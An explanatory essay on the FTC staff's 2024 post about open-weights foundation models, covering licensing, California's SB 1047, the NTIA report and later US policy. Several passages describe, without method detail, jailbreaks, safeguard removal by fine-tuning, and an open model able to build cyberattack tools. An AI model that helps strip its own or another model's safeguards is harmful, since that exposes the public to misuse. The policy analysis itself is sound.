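# The FTC staff post "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" (2024) and its removal

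## Open weights, the FTC and the policy dispute of 2024

On July 10, 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its staff published a short post called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" on the agency's technology blog. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model. The staff described how such models could help competition and how they could hurt consumers. The post disappeared from the agency's website around September 1, 2025, under Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, and the FTC gave no public explanation.

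### What a person can do with the weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The model's weights determine that output. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using a very large number of examples until the model does roughly what its developer wants. The result is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy.

The developer of a closed model keeps those files private. Customers use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers, usually for a fee per use. They see only their inputs and the model's outputs. The developer can log or refuse requests, change the model, or close an account.

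Someone who holds the weights depends on none of this. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the practical differences in a report later that July. A holder can run the model on a local machine or on rented servers, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. Researchers can examine the weights directly, while an API customer can only guess at how the model works from its answers. A holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

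The same technique removes safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse a request for, say, malware comes largely from training, and more training can undo it. One person can do this and then share the altered model with everyone else. Closed models are also vulnerable. Users trick them with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers have removed protections from OpenAI's GPT-4 by fine-tuning it through the company's own API. The NTIA still concluded that open-weights models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can also change a closed model for all its users at once, but it cannot change copies of an open-weights model that people have already downloaded.

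For that reason, a release is nearly irreversible. A developer can ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the files down, but people who already have them can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central host to send a takedown request to. Legal demands are more likely to work against very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centers, than against a small model on a laptop.

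This creates a timing problem for governments. A restriction is most useful before a model is released, but most research on what models can do uses models that are already out. The NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive too late for the model concerned. Developers can limit a release without withholding the model entirely, either by giving the weights only to vetted researchers or by releasing the model in stages and watching for problems at each one.

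### Why open weights are not the same as open source

People in the industry often call these models "open source", a term from software. An open-source license lets anyone read, change and redistribute a program's source code (the text programmers write) and use it for any purpose, including to compete with its author. With an AI model, the weights are only part of what an outsider would need for comparable freedom. The training code, training data and license terms also matter.

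Llama 3.1, a family of language models that Meta released on July 23, 2024, shows how much the two ideas can differ. Anyone who accepted the terms could download the weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the models. The materials listed in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) do not include the training data, so outsiders could alter the models but not rebuild them or check what data they were trained on.

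The agreement describes the materials as "proprietary" and grants a free license with conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. Because only that month counts, the clause doesn't apply to start-ups that pass the threshold later. Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must begin the new model's name with "Llama". The license also incorporates an acceptable use policy that prohibits, among other things, using the model for military work, weapons development, malware, fraud, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure.

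Software with conditions like these would not be open source in the usual sense. The MIT License, one of the most common open-source licenses, does not ban any uses or limit the size of the user. *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, a compliance guide from the Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, classes the previous Llama generation's license as proprietary. That license had a similar 700-million-user limit, and the guide notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had not approved it.

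Meta could enforce its terms in court, but it could not remotely disable a model that someone had downloaded. A user who breaks the agreement can lose the license and must then delete the files, but Meta cannot see whether the user has done so. Enforcement was opaque across the industry. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers ten leading developers. All ten disclosed which uses they banned, but only three disclosed how they enforced the bans.

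The FTC chose its wording with this confusion in mind. Two days after the Llama 3.1 release, Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that the software definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI". Khan said that, as a starting point, the agency used "open-weights models" for models whose weights are publicly available. Khan also warned, without naming Llama, that a developer could publish weights under terms that kept others from competing in earnest.

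### The FTC and its technologists

The FTC protects competition and consumers under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It can also challenge mergers under the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute.

The legal tests for consumer protection are fairly precise, and the FTC (2025) restates them in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If a company lied about its model's safety, that would be an ordinary deception case. An unfairness case against the release of weights would be much harder to bring, because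 the Commission would have to weigh the fraud that the release made possible against any benefits to competition and consumer choice.

The agency had already used its powers on AI. It banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after alleging that the technology had wrongly identified people as shoplifters (FTC, 2025). But its staff wrote in the FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns.

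The Office of Technology, whose staff wrote the open-weights post, was then about a year and a half old. The commissioners had voted 4–0 to create it, and the FTC (2023) announced it in February 2023, with Chief Technologist Stephanie T. Nguyen as its head. The office was to support investigations and lawsuits, advise the Commission on policy and research, and follow market trends in public. Casework came first, and the Chief Technologist's founding post, the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, gives the example of examining the claims for an AI product to see whether it is "oozing with snake oil". The blog was part of the office's public work, and the FTC's index of it lists posts on connected cars, voice cloning, common software flaws and the "clean rooms" in which companies combine their data.

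A post of this kind has no legal force. The Commission can bind a company only by winning or settling a case and issuing an order, or by completing a formal rulemaking with public hearings. Even guidance issued by the commissioners lacks "the force or effect of law", according to the FTC's index of guidance documents. Staff views rank lower, and a blog post does not respond to a company's request for advice. Even when staff give advice that a company formally requested, the Commission can later withdraw it and sue, under the agency's regulations as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Advisory Opinions*.

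Lawyers still read the posts closely because the people who write them also work on investigations. Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025), a law firm's note on a later staff post, told clients that the post was not formal guidance but probably reflected the agency's approach to enforcement. A commentary listed on the legal news site JD Supra more bluntly accused the FTC of a habit of "creating legal obligations through blog posts", citing the Office of Technology's blog. Blog posts do not create legal obligations, but cautious compliance departments probably behave much as if they do.

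### The summer of 2024 and California's SB 1047

The FTC staff published their post while developers were arguing over whether AI models should be open. O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI* that OpenAI favored closed models to guard against misuse, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied for openness as better for innovation. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to recommend a policy by July, and its report appeared on July 30, less than three weeks after the FTC post.

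California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by the governor's count, was closer to passing a law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 early in the year, and the Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

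The bill targeted "critical harms", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight and doing what would be a serious crime; and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

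Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those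 maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

Critics thought SB 1047 would scare developers away from publishing weights. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, made this case to the FTC at an open meeting on August 1 (*Comments of Andy Jung*, 2024). Jung praised the staff post and argued that the FTC's existing powers over deception and unfairness were a better way to deal with harmful uses. Jung said the bill would create an agency to license open-weights models and would severely punish "even well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models are misused".

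The licensing charge does not fit the bill that passed four weeks later. Its nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved updates to the thresholds but would not have licensed developers. The worry about misuse is better supported. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that both liability and the shutdown duty covered models that developers "directly control". In the bill's text, that limit applies to shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports, so Meta would not have had to shut down a stranger's copy of a covered Llama model. The limit does not apply to the duty of reasonable care. Developers also had to take reasonable care that "derivatives", a term that included unmodified copies and many modified ones, did not pose an unreasonable risk, and their testing had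 to account for people removing the safeguards.

For a closed model, that depends on how well the developer guards its servers, but the developer of an open model has to judge before release what any downloader might do. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in exchange for access. Llama 3.1's license contains a clause of that general type, under which users agree to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use.

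Supporters saw the duties as modest compared with the possible harms. The legislature's findings warned that future AI could help to spread weapons of mass destruction, and Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called its contents "basic safety guardrails" in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). They had a fair point against Jung's alternative, because the FTC mostly acts once a company has done something wrong or is about to. If a model can't be recalled, even a successful case after its release would leave every copy in place.

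Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) welcomed the veto, saying that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that the result could be a "false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a California-only law if Congress did nothing. The message did not mention open models.

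## What the FTC staff post argued

### The surviving wording

The staff made a cautiously optimistic case for open weights and warned about fraud. Parts of the post survive in documents others published while it was online. The longest quotation is in NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its July 2024 report, and a July 2025 copy of the FTC's blog index shows the first part of the same sentence. The staff wrote that the history of open-source software "provides a vision of the value that could result" from open-weights models. They expected more innovation, stronger competition, better consumer choice and lower costs.

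The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, quoted what it described as the post's conclusion. In that passage, the staff repeated most of the list and added that the models could "generally benefit the public", as open-source software had. In both sentences, the staff described the benefits only as possible, using the words "could" and "potential". Some of their supporters were less careful, including Jung, the TechFreedom lawyer, who told the commissioners that open-weights models "enable" these gains, as if they had already occurred.

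In the title and in these sentences, the staff used "open-weights" for AI models and "open-source" for software. This let them compare the two without implying that a downloadable model gives users all the freedoms of open-source software. Llama 3.1, for example, does not. Khan explained the choice two weeks later, and a 2025 OECD paper also concluded that the term "open source" does not fully describe AI.

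Jung's remarks preserve another of the post's arguments, that running a model on a consumer's own device instead of a company's servers improves "privacy, security, and auditability". Someone who runs a model on their phone gets the same privacy as a hospital that runs one on its own machines. Auditors benefit because a saved copy of the model stays the same from one test to the next.

The security gain is less certain, since the owner has to protect the device and replace a faulty model without the developer's help. People who wanted this kind of privacy also usually had to accept a weaker model, because the largest models could not run on a laptop or phone. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the NTIA that some models, such as Mistral 7B, already could.

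By Jung's account, the staff cautioned that "lowered costs and barriers" would also help malicious actors, who could use open-weights models for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". A scammer who downloads a model pays no API fee and has no account for the developer to close. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of criminals using WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, to write malware and convincing phishing emails. It is hard to know how much fraud open weights add, because scammers can also trick closed models into helping them.

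In a later summary of its technology work up to January 2025, the FTC said the post had discussed the "benefits and pitfalls" of open-weights models for both competition and consumer protection, expanding on remarks Khan made at an agency summit in January 2024. Khan had called there for scrutiny of bottlenecks in the AI industry and for liability that matched "capability and control". That liability principle is hard to apply to open weights because the developer creates the model's capabilities but gives up most of its control on the day of release.

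### Khan's argument to start-ups

Khan made a fuller economic case in her July 25 speech at Y Combinator. She gave the example of Linux, an open-source operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange and CERN's particle accelerators. She told the founders that some of Y Combinator's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software, because proprietary software would have put too many obstacles in their way.

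AI start-ups face a larger obstacle, since a foundation model requires skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power and data. Khan said this had given the biggest technology companies a head start. FTC staff had raised the concern a year earlier, in a June 2023 post that survives as Competition Policy International's *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. They wrote that if a handful of firms controlled these inputs, they might use that control to distort competition. The law firm Vinson & Elkins was skeptical, arguing in *Generating Scrutiny* that investment was heavy and new firms kept entering, so people in the market evidently did not think entry was futile. That argument is fair for companies that can raise billions of dollars, but it does not address small start-ups that need a model and cannot afford to train one.

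Khan argued that open weights would spare such a company the cost of training a model. It could put its money into its product, and venture capitalists could fund new uses of AI instead of paying one start-up after another to build a basic model. The company would also depend less on its suppliers. Khan spoke of freeing start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", such as a sudden, large increase in the price of API access.

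Khan also gave three warnings in the speech. The first was about "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which a company uses openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then restricts access once they depend on it. FTC staff had used the phrase in 2023, when they wrote that such tactics could "lock-in customers and lock-out competition", as Vinson & Elkins noted. Khan's example was Facebook. The FTC alleged in a lawsuit against Meta that the company had let outside developers build apps that connected to Facebook, then cut back access for those that challenged it. Khan said that the Justice Department's cases against Google involved similar conduct.

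The Facebook example fits open weights only in part. Meta could cut off apps that needed a connection to Facebook, but a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It can only withhold its next model, which may have a similar effect in a field where a model can fall behind within months. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a 2026 essay, reports that Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its newest models and that Alibaba increasingly offers its models only through an API.

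Khan's second caution concerned restrictive licenses. *A New Measure For GenAI Competition* distinguishes two ways license terms affect competition. They influence how much rivals can learn from a model when developing their own, and they determine who can build products on it. A license could therefore allow thousands of chatbots to be built on a model while preventing anyone from using it to develop a better one.

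Khan's third caution was that people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to create sexually explicit images of others, including children, without their consent. Khan did not propose restricting open weights in response. The speech presented openness as only one way to help start-ups. It also covered the FTC's action against noncompete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, and its inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

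### How an open model can limit a closed model's price

Khan's point about API prices can hold even if some start-ups don't use an open model, because a company can benefit just from being able to switch to one. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A start-up sells software that summarizes contracts. It sends a million requests a month to a closed model at 2 cents each, so it pays the developer $20,000 a month. Its revenue exceeds its other expenses by $60,000 a month, which leaves $40,000 in profit. If no other model could do the work, the developer could raise its price to almost 6 cents without forcing the start-up to shut down.

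Then another company releases an open-weights model that does the job just as well. The start-up could rent servers to run it for $30,000 a month. Switching would take $60,000 of engineering work, or $5,000 a month spread over a year. The total of $35,000 a month comes to 3.5 cents a request. If the closed developer raises its price to 5 cents, the start-up can leave and save $15,000 a month. A developer that expects this will charge less than 3.5 cents, if it can still make money at that price. The start-up then benefits from the open model without ever downloading it.

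The limit is a loose one. The developer can still raise its price by nearly 75 percent, and the protection weakens or disappears if the alternative is worse:

| The start-up's alternative | Monthly cost of switching | Price the developer can approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| An equally good open model | $35,000 | 3.5 cents |
| A weaker model that loses it $10,000 a month in sales | $45,000 | 4.5 cents |
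| A weaker model that loses it $30,000 a month in sales | $65,000 | 6 cents |
| An equally good model that costs $60,000 a month to run | $65,000 | 6 cents |
| A model whose license forbids this use | Cannot switch | 6 cents |

In the last three cases, the start-up is no better off than if no open model were available. A real developer also sets prices for many customers at once, so if only a few of them could switch, it might raise the price anyway and lose those customers.

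Whether the quality gap matters depends on the product. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That lag would probably be acceptable in a tool that summarizes contracts, but a company selling the most capable coding assistant might lose its customers because of it.

The cost of computing depends partly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate the cloud market and are among the large companies Khan was worried about. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told the NTIA that nothing obliged the major providers to host open models or stopped them from favoring their own. A start-up that holds the weights can at least take them to another provider. The NTIA went further and wrote that companies could switch between open models "without added costs", which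 is too optimistic because engineers usually adapt their prompts and tests to one model and have to repeat some of that work for the next.

The essay that daily.dev summarizes compares open-weights models to generic drugs, which keep down the price of branded ones. The comparison is partly right, but a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, while an open model is a different product whose developer may stop releasing new versions.

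### Is open-source software a good guide?

The staff's optimism relied heavily on the history of software, and AI models do resemble software in how cheaply they can be copied. The NTIA compared models to books and television shows, which cost a lot to produce once and very little to reproduce. The same is true of software, so a developer that gives away its work can serve many more people at little extra cost to itself. The NTIA credited open-source software with adding trillions of dollars to the world economy. But running a large model takes expensive computers, while a copied program often runs on a machine its user already owns.

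Open-weights models and open-source programs differ more in how they are made. One programmer with an ordinary computer can write a useful part of an open-source program, and thousands of people can improve it over the years, which is roughly how Linux grew. A large foundation model needs a long training run on thousands of specialized chips. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, according to the NTIA. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $7 billion on a conservative estimate, when leading universities had only hundreds. Volunteers could adapt Llama, but they could not easily train a replacement if Meta stopped releasing it. The barrier can fall, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed by building competitive models at much lower cost, but DeepSeek is also a well-equipped laboratory.

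Weights are also much harder to read than source code. When a program fails, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and submit the fix for others to check. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and an engineer usually cannot identify the ones that caused a false answer. The engineer can train the model further, but then has to test whether that fixed the problem or created a new one. The research organization RAND told the NTIA that, as with open-source software, more people examining a model would find flaws that its developer had missed. That seems right, but the flaws they found would still be hard to repair.

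Improvements are also harder to combine. The NTIA quoted researchers who observed that developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback and records that help closed developers improve their products. Users also customize open models heavily, which splits their efforts among many versions. The researchers thought new methods for merging models might recover some of the benefits of shared software development.

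Nobel and colleagues object to the software analogy more generally, arguing that it has led policymakers to treat AI as either open or closed. An AI system has many components, including computing power, data, code, weights and the people who build it, and each can be more or less open. The staff's term avoids some of this confusion because it names the component that a developer has released. But releasing the weights may not be enough to produce the benefits the staff hoped for. The NTIA warned that open weights alone could make a market look more competitive than it was, while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and expertise.

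The history of software also supports Khan's caution about who owns an open model. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, which many researchers use to build AI systems. The policy researcher Alex Engler, whom the NTIA quoted, argued that this may have strengthened both companies by giving them the benefit of outsiders' research and a supply of engineers trained on their tools. Open-source software lowered costs for start-ups but also helped some large companies stay large, so its record is a weaker argument for open weights than the staff's quoted sentences suggest.

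Signatories of a July 2026 industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) still used the comparison to defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. They described distillation as part of a tradition of building on earlier technology that had driven innovation since the rise of open-source software.

### TechFreedom's response

On August 1, Jung argued to the FTC that its existing powers were better than California's SB 1047. The argument started from the harms the staff described, which Jung called "right in the Commission's wheelhouse". Jung described the powers over deception and unfairness as "time-tested" and said they came with checks and balances and would leave room for useful technology to develop. The passages Jung quoted from the post do not mention the California bill, so the preference for existing powers over the bill was TechFreedom's own.

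Jung also praised the Commission for choosing to "publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize" open-weights models, which overstated the staff post's support, since it also covered their pitfalls. In these remarks, Jung addressed only consumer harm, not Khan's warnings a week earlier about companies that later close their models or write restrictive licenses. Those are competition problems, which the deception and unfairness powers Jung recommended were not designed to address.

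Even for fraud, existing law works best against someone the FTC can find. The FTC can sue a company that openly sells a deceptive AI service, but an anonymous scammer who runs a downloaded model on a private computer is much harder to reach, and no developer has a record of the requests.

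## Federal policy on open weights, from the NTIA report to 2026

### The inquiry behind the NTIA report

When the FTC staff published their post, the NTIA was finishing a much larger inquiry into open weights. The inquiry began with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to send the president a report with recommendations.

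The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

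The NTIA ran the inquiry for the department. It requested comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its findings on July 30 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

### How the NTIA measured marginal risk

Many of the harms people associate with AI do not depend on open weights. A scammer can write a phishing email with a closed model, or without AI. The NTIA therefore tried to isolate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. It set three conditions:

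1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class.
2. The risk is greater with dual-use foundation models than with smaller AI models or with other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future releases would add to the risk from weights that people can already download. This condition matters mostly for proposals to restrict releases, because a restriction cannot recall old models.

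One of the NTIA's examples was fake sexual images of real people, including children. On the first condition, the developer of a closed image generator can block requests for such images, while someone who has an open model's weights can fine-tune it on photographs of the victim. Closed models can also produce these images, and one was used to make the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. But the NTIA judged that open models had let people make such images much faster and in much greater numbers, enough to overwhelm police and the moderators of online platforms.

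The result for the second condition is mixed. Before generative AI, making a realistic fake took a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software, so the new models clearly added to the risk from older tools. But these models were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that the NTIA discussed, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10 billion the agency treated as the order's minimum. The third condition is even harder to meet, because people already have these models on their computers.

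The harm from the images was serious and already happening, but it was a weak reason to restrict the weights of very large models, as the NTIA itself said when it listed the drawbacks of restrictions. The NTIA still described the images as a marginal risk of open foundation models, which does not fit a strict reading of its second condition.

The NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, helped people with weapons more than information already on the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing and similar deception might be the largest part of that risk in the near term.

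Under this method, each dangerous release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could do great damage even if each one added little risk. The NTIA partly acknowledged this weakness when it cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe, but it gave no rule for when the accumulated risk becomes too high.

### Monitoring instead of restrictions

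The NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. It wrote that the evidence was insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also make evidence harder to collect, because much of the research on what models can do relies on open weights. The agency added that restrictions might push investment and talent abroad, and that some commenters believed the First Amendment protected publishing weights.

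NTIA's press release was more favorable to openness than its report. In the release, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness", although in the report it had considered a policy of simply promoting openness and found that it had "significant drawbacks".

The monitoring program had three stages. The government would first collect evidence, including from audits of closed models, whose abilities usually appear in open models later. Next, it would measure what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Finally, if a risk crossed a preset threshold, officials would consider acting, for example by limiting access to a class of models.

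An appendix illustrates this with weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to obtain. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the template recommends that the government consider restricting the models or the materials. If the materials came only from heavily regulated suppliers, it recommends restricting models when an average person could build the weapon, but doing nothing when building it would take someone with a master's degree.

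The NTIA also warned against relying on model size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests despite falling below the order's minimum size. The larger obstacle to the NTIA's recommendation was that the government, by the agency's own account, did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Where the NTIA and the FTC staff differed

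The NTIA quoted the FTC post in the part of its competition chapter about risks. The quotation follows a passage on how large companies might give away models to set industry standards, push out competitors and benefit from outsiders' unpaid work. The NTIA used the staff's optimism about open-source software as a counterargument.

The NTIA expected the benefits to be narrower than the surviving sentences of the FTC staff post suggest. It thought open weights were unlikely to much affect competition among the developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power whether or not others publish their weights. It expected more competition among companies that build products on those models, such as chatbots and tools for legal analysis. Khan's argument to start-ups mainly concerned these companies, so the two agencies' views were closer than they first appear. But a reader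 who saw only the staff's promise of "driving competition" could easily expect open weights to weaken the leading laboratories, which the NTIA did not expect.

The agency also objected that if customers can use open models for free, developers may earn less and have less reason to pay for expensive research. This objection does not appear in the surviving parts of the FTC post.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the NTIA's wider remit. The agency advises the president, and under the executive order it had to address security as well as markets. It considered whether China and other "countries of concern" could use American weights for military planning, drone swarms or intelligence work. Those countries might also need fewer of the advanced chips the United States was trying to keep from them, because they could download finished models.

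On the other hand, the NTIA thought that American open models could strengthen alliances and discourage developing countries from adopting rivals' models. It assumed an American lead, writing that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. Two years later, Congress was worried about American companies that had built their products on Chinese weights.

### Federal policy under the second Trump administration

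President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but his administration was friendlier to open weights than the NTIA had been. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models as useful to start-ups and valuable in the competition with other countries. It let developers decide whether to release weights and called for the government to support those that did.

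Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, made the economic case for open models in a speech on September 18, 2025, a little over two weeks after the FTC post disappeared. According to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025), she said that being able to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups". Khan had made nearly the same argument at Y Combinator. Slater also attached conditions, saying that a "truly open" model could promote competition "if done correctly". Either condition could cover Khan's objection to licenses that prevent real competition.

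Federal policy turned back to security in 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government examine powerful new models before release. In early August, an official said the administration had completed the framework for these voluntary reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would focus on the cybersecurity risks of the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing three people familiar with the policy, they wrote that it would not cover open-weights models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering only open models made by US companies.

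The exemption has a practical rationale, since open models were generally less capable than the best closed ones and many come from start-ups with little money for a government review. It also makes little difference to Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer. But a review before release matters most for an open model, because the developer cannot correct or withdraw it afterward. The NTIA had recommended that the government define which dual-use models should undergo testing before an open-weight release. If the reports are right, the 2026 framework exempts those releases.

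The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption is therefore known only from anonymous accounts, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has limits, such as a capability level above which an open model would need a review.

Congress meanwhile considered promoting American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage their use and publicize the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that called the bill a sign of anxiety in Washington. The bill advanced on September 1, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.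 Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

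### The industry's case for open weights

On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and other organizations published Microsoft's joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, and so did OpenAI, which had favored closed models two years earlier. Anthropic did not sign it.

The signatories argued on economic grounds that most work does not need the best model available. A hospital or factory could use a small, specialized model for routine tasks and pay for an advanced one only when necessary. They thought this would keep AI affordable as its use spread to billions of everyday tasks. Like the NTIA, they valued the control over data and suppliers that comes with holding the weights, and added that an organization could keep any improvements it made to its model.

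There is good evidence of demand, some of it from critics of Chinese AI. In a joint report published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and close to the best in performance. Their main examples were Airbnb, Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, and DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

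The signatories also argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Relying on a few closed models, they said, would also create a few points of failure, and outsiders might not notice when one of the models went wrong. They drew a comparison with open-source software, arguing that transparency could make it more secure than secrecy would.

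This part of the case is weaker. The signatories gave no examples of open models that had become safer because outsiders examined them, and a flaw in a model's weights is harder to repair than one in a program. Defenders could also get advanced tools without those tools being released to everyone. RAND had told the NTIA that giving selected people controlled access to a model could provide many of the same benefits at less risk. Controlled access would suit a large bank better than a small software project whose volunteers might never be selected.

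Many signatories also had a commercial interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers that companies use to run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips. Their interest does not make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why companies that compete in AI signed the same letter.

### The case for controls

The signatories conceded their opponents' central point, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition, but that is only the strictest of several options. The NTIA had listed others in 2024, including mandatory staged release, government approval of licenses, export controls and limits on which models sites such as Hugging Face could host. Most of these would delay or narrow a release without preventing it.

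In 2024, the main weakness of the case for restricting open models was a lack of evidence that they had dangerous abilities, but such evidence later emerged in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee reported that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model yet. The committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

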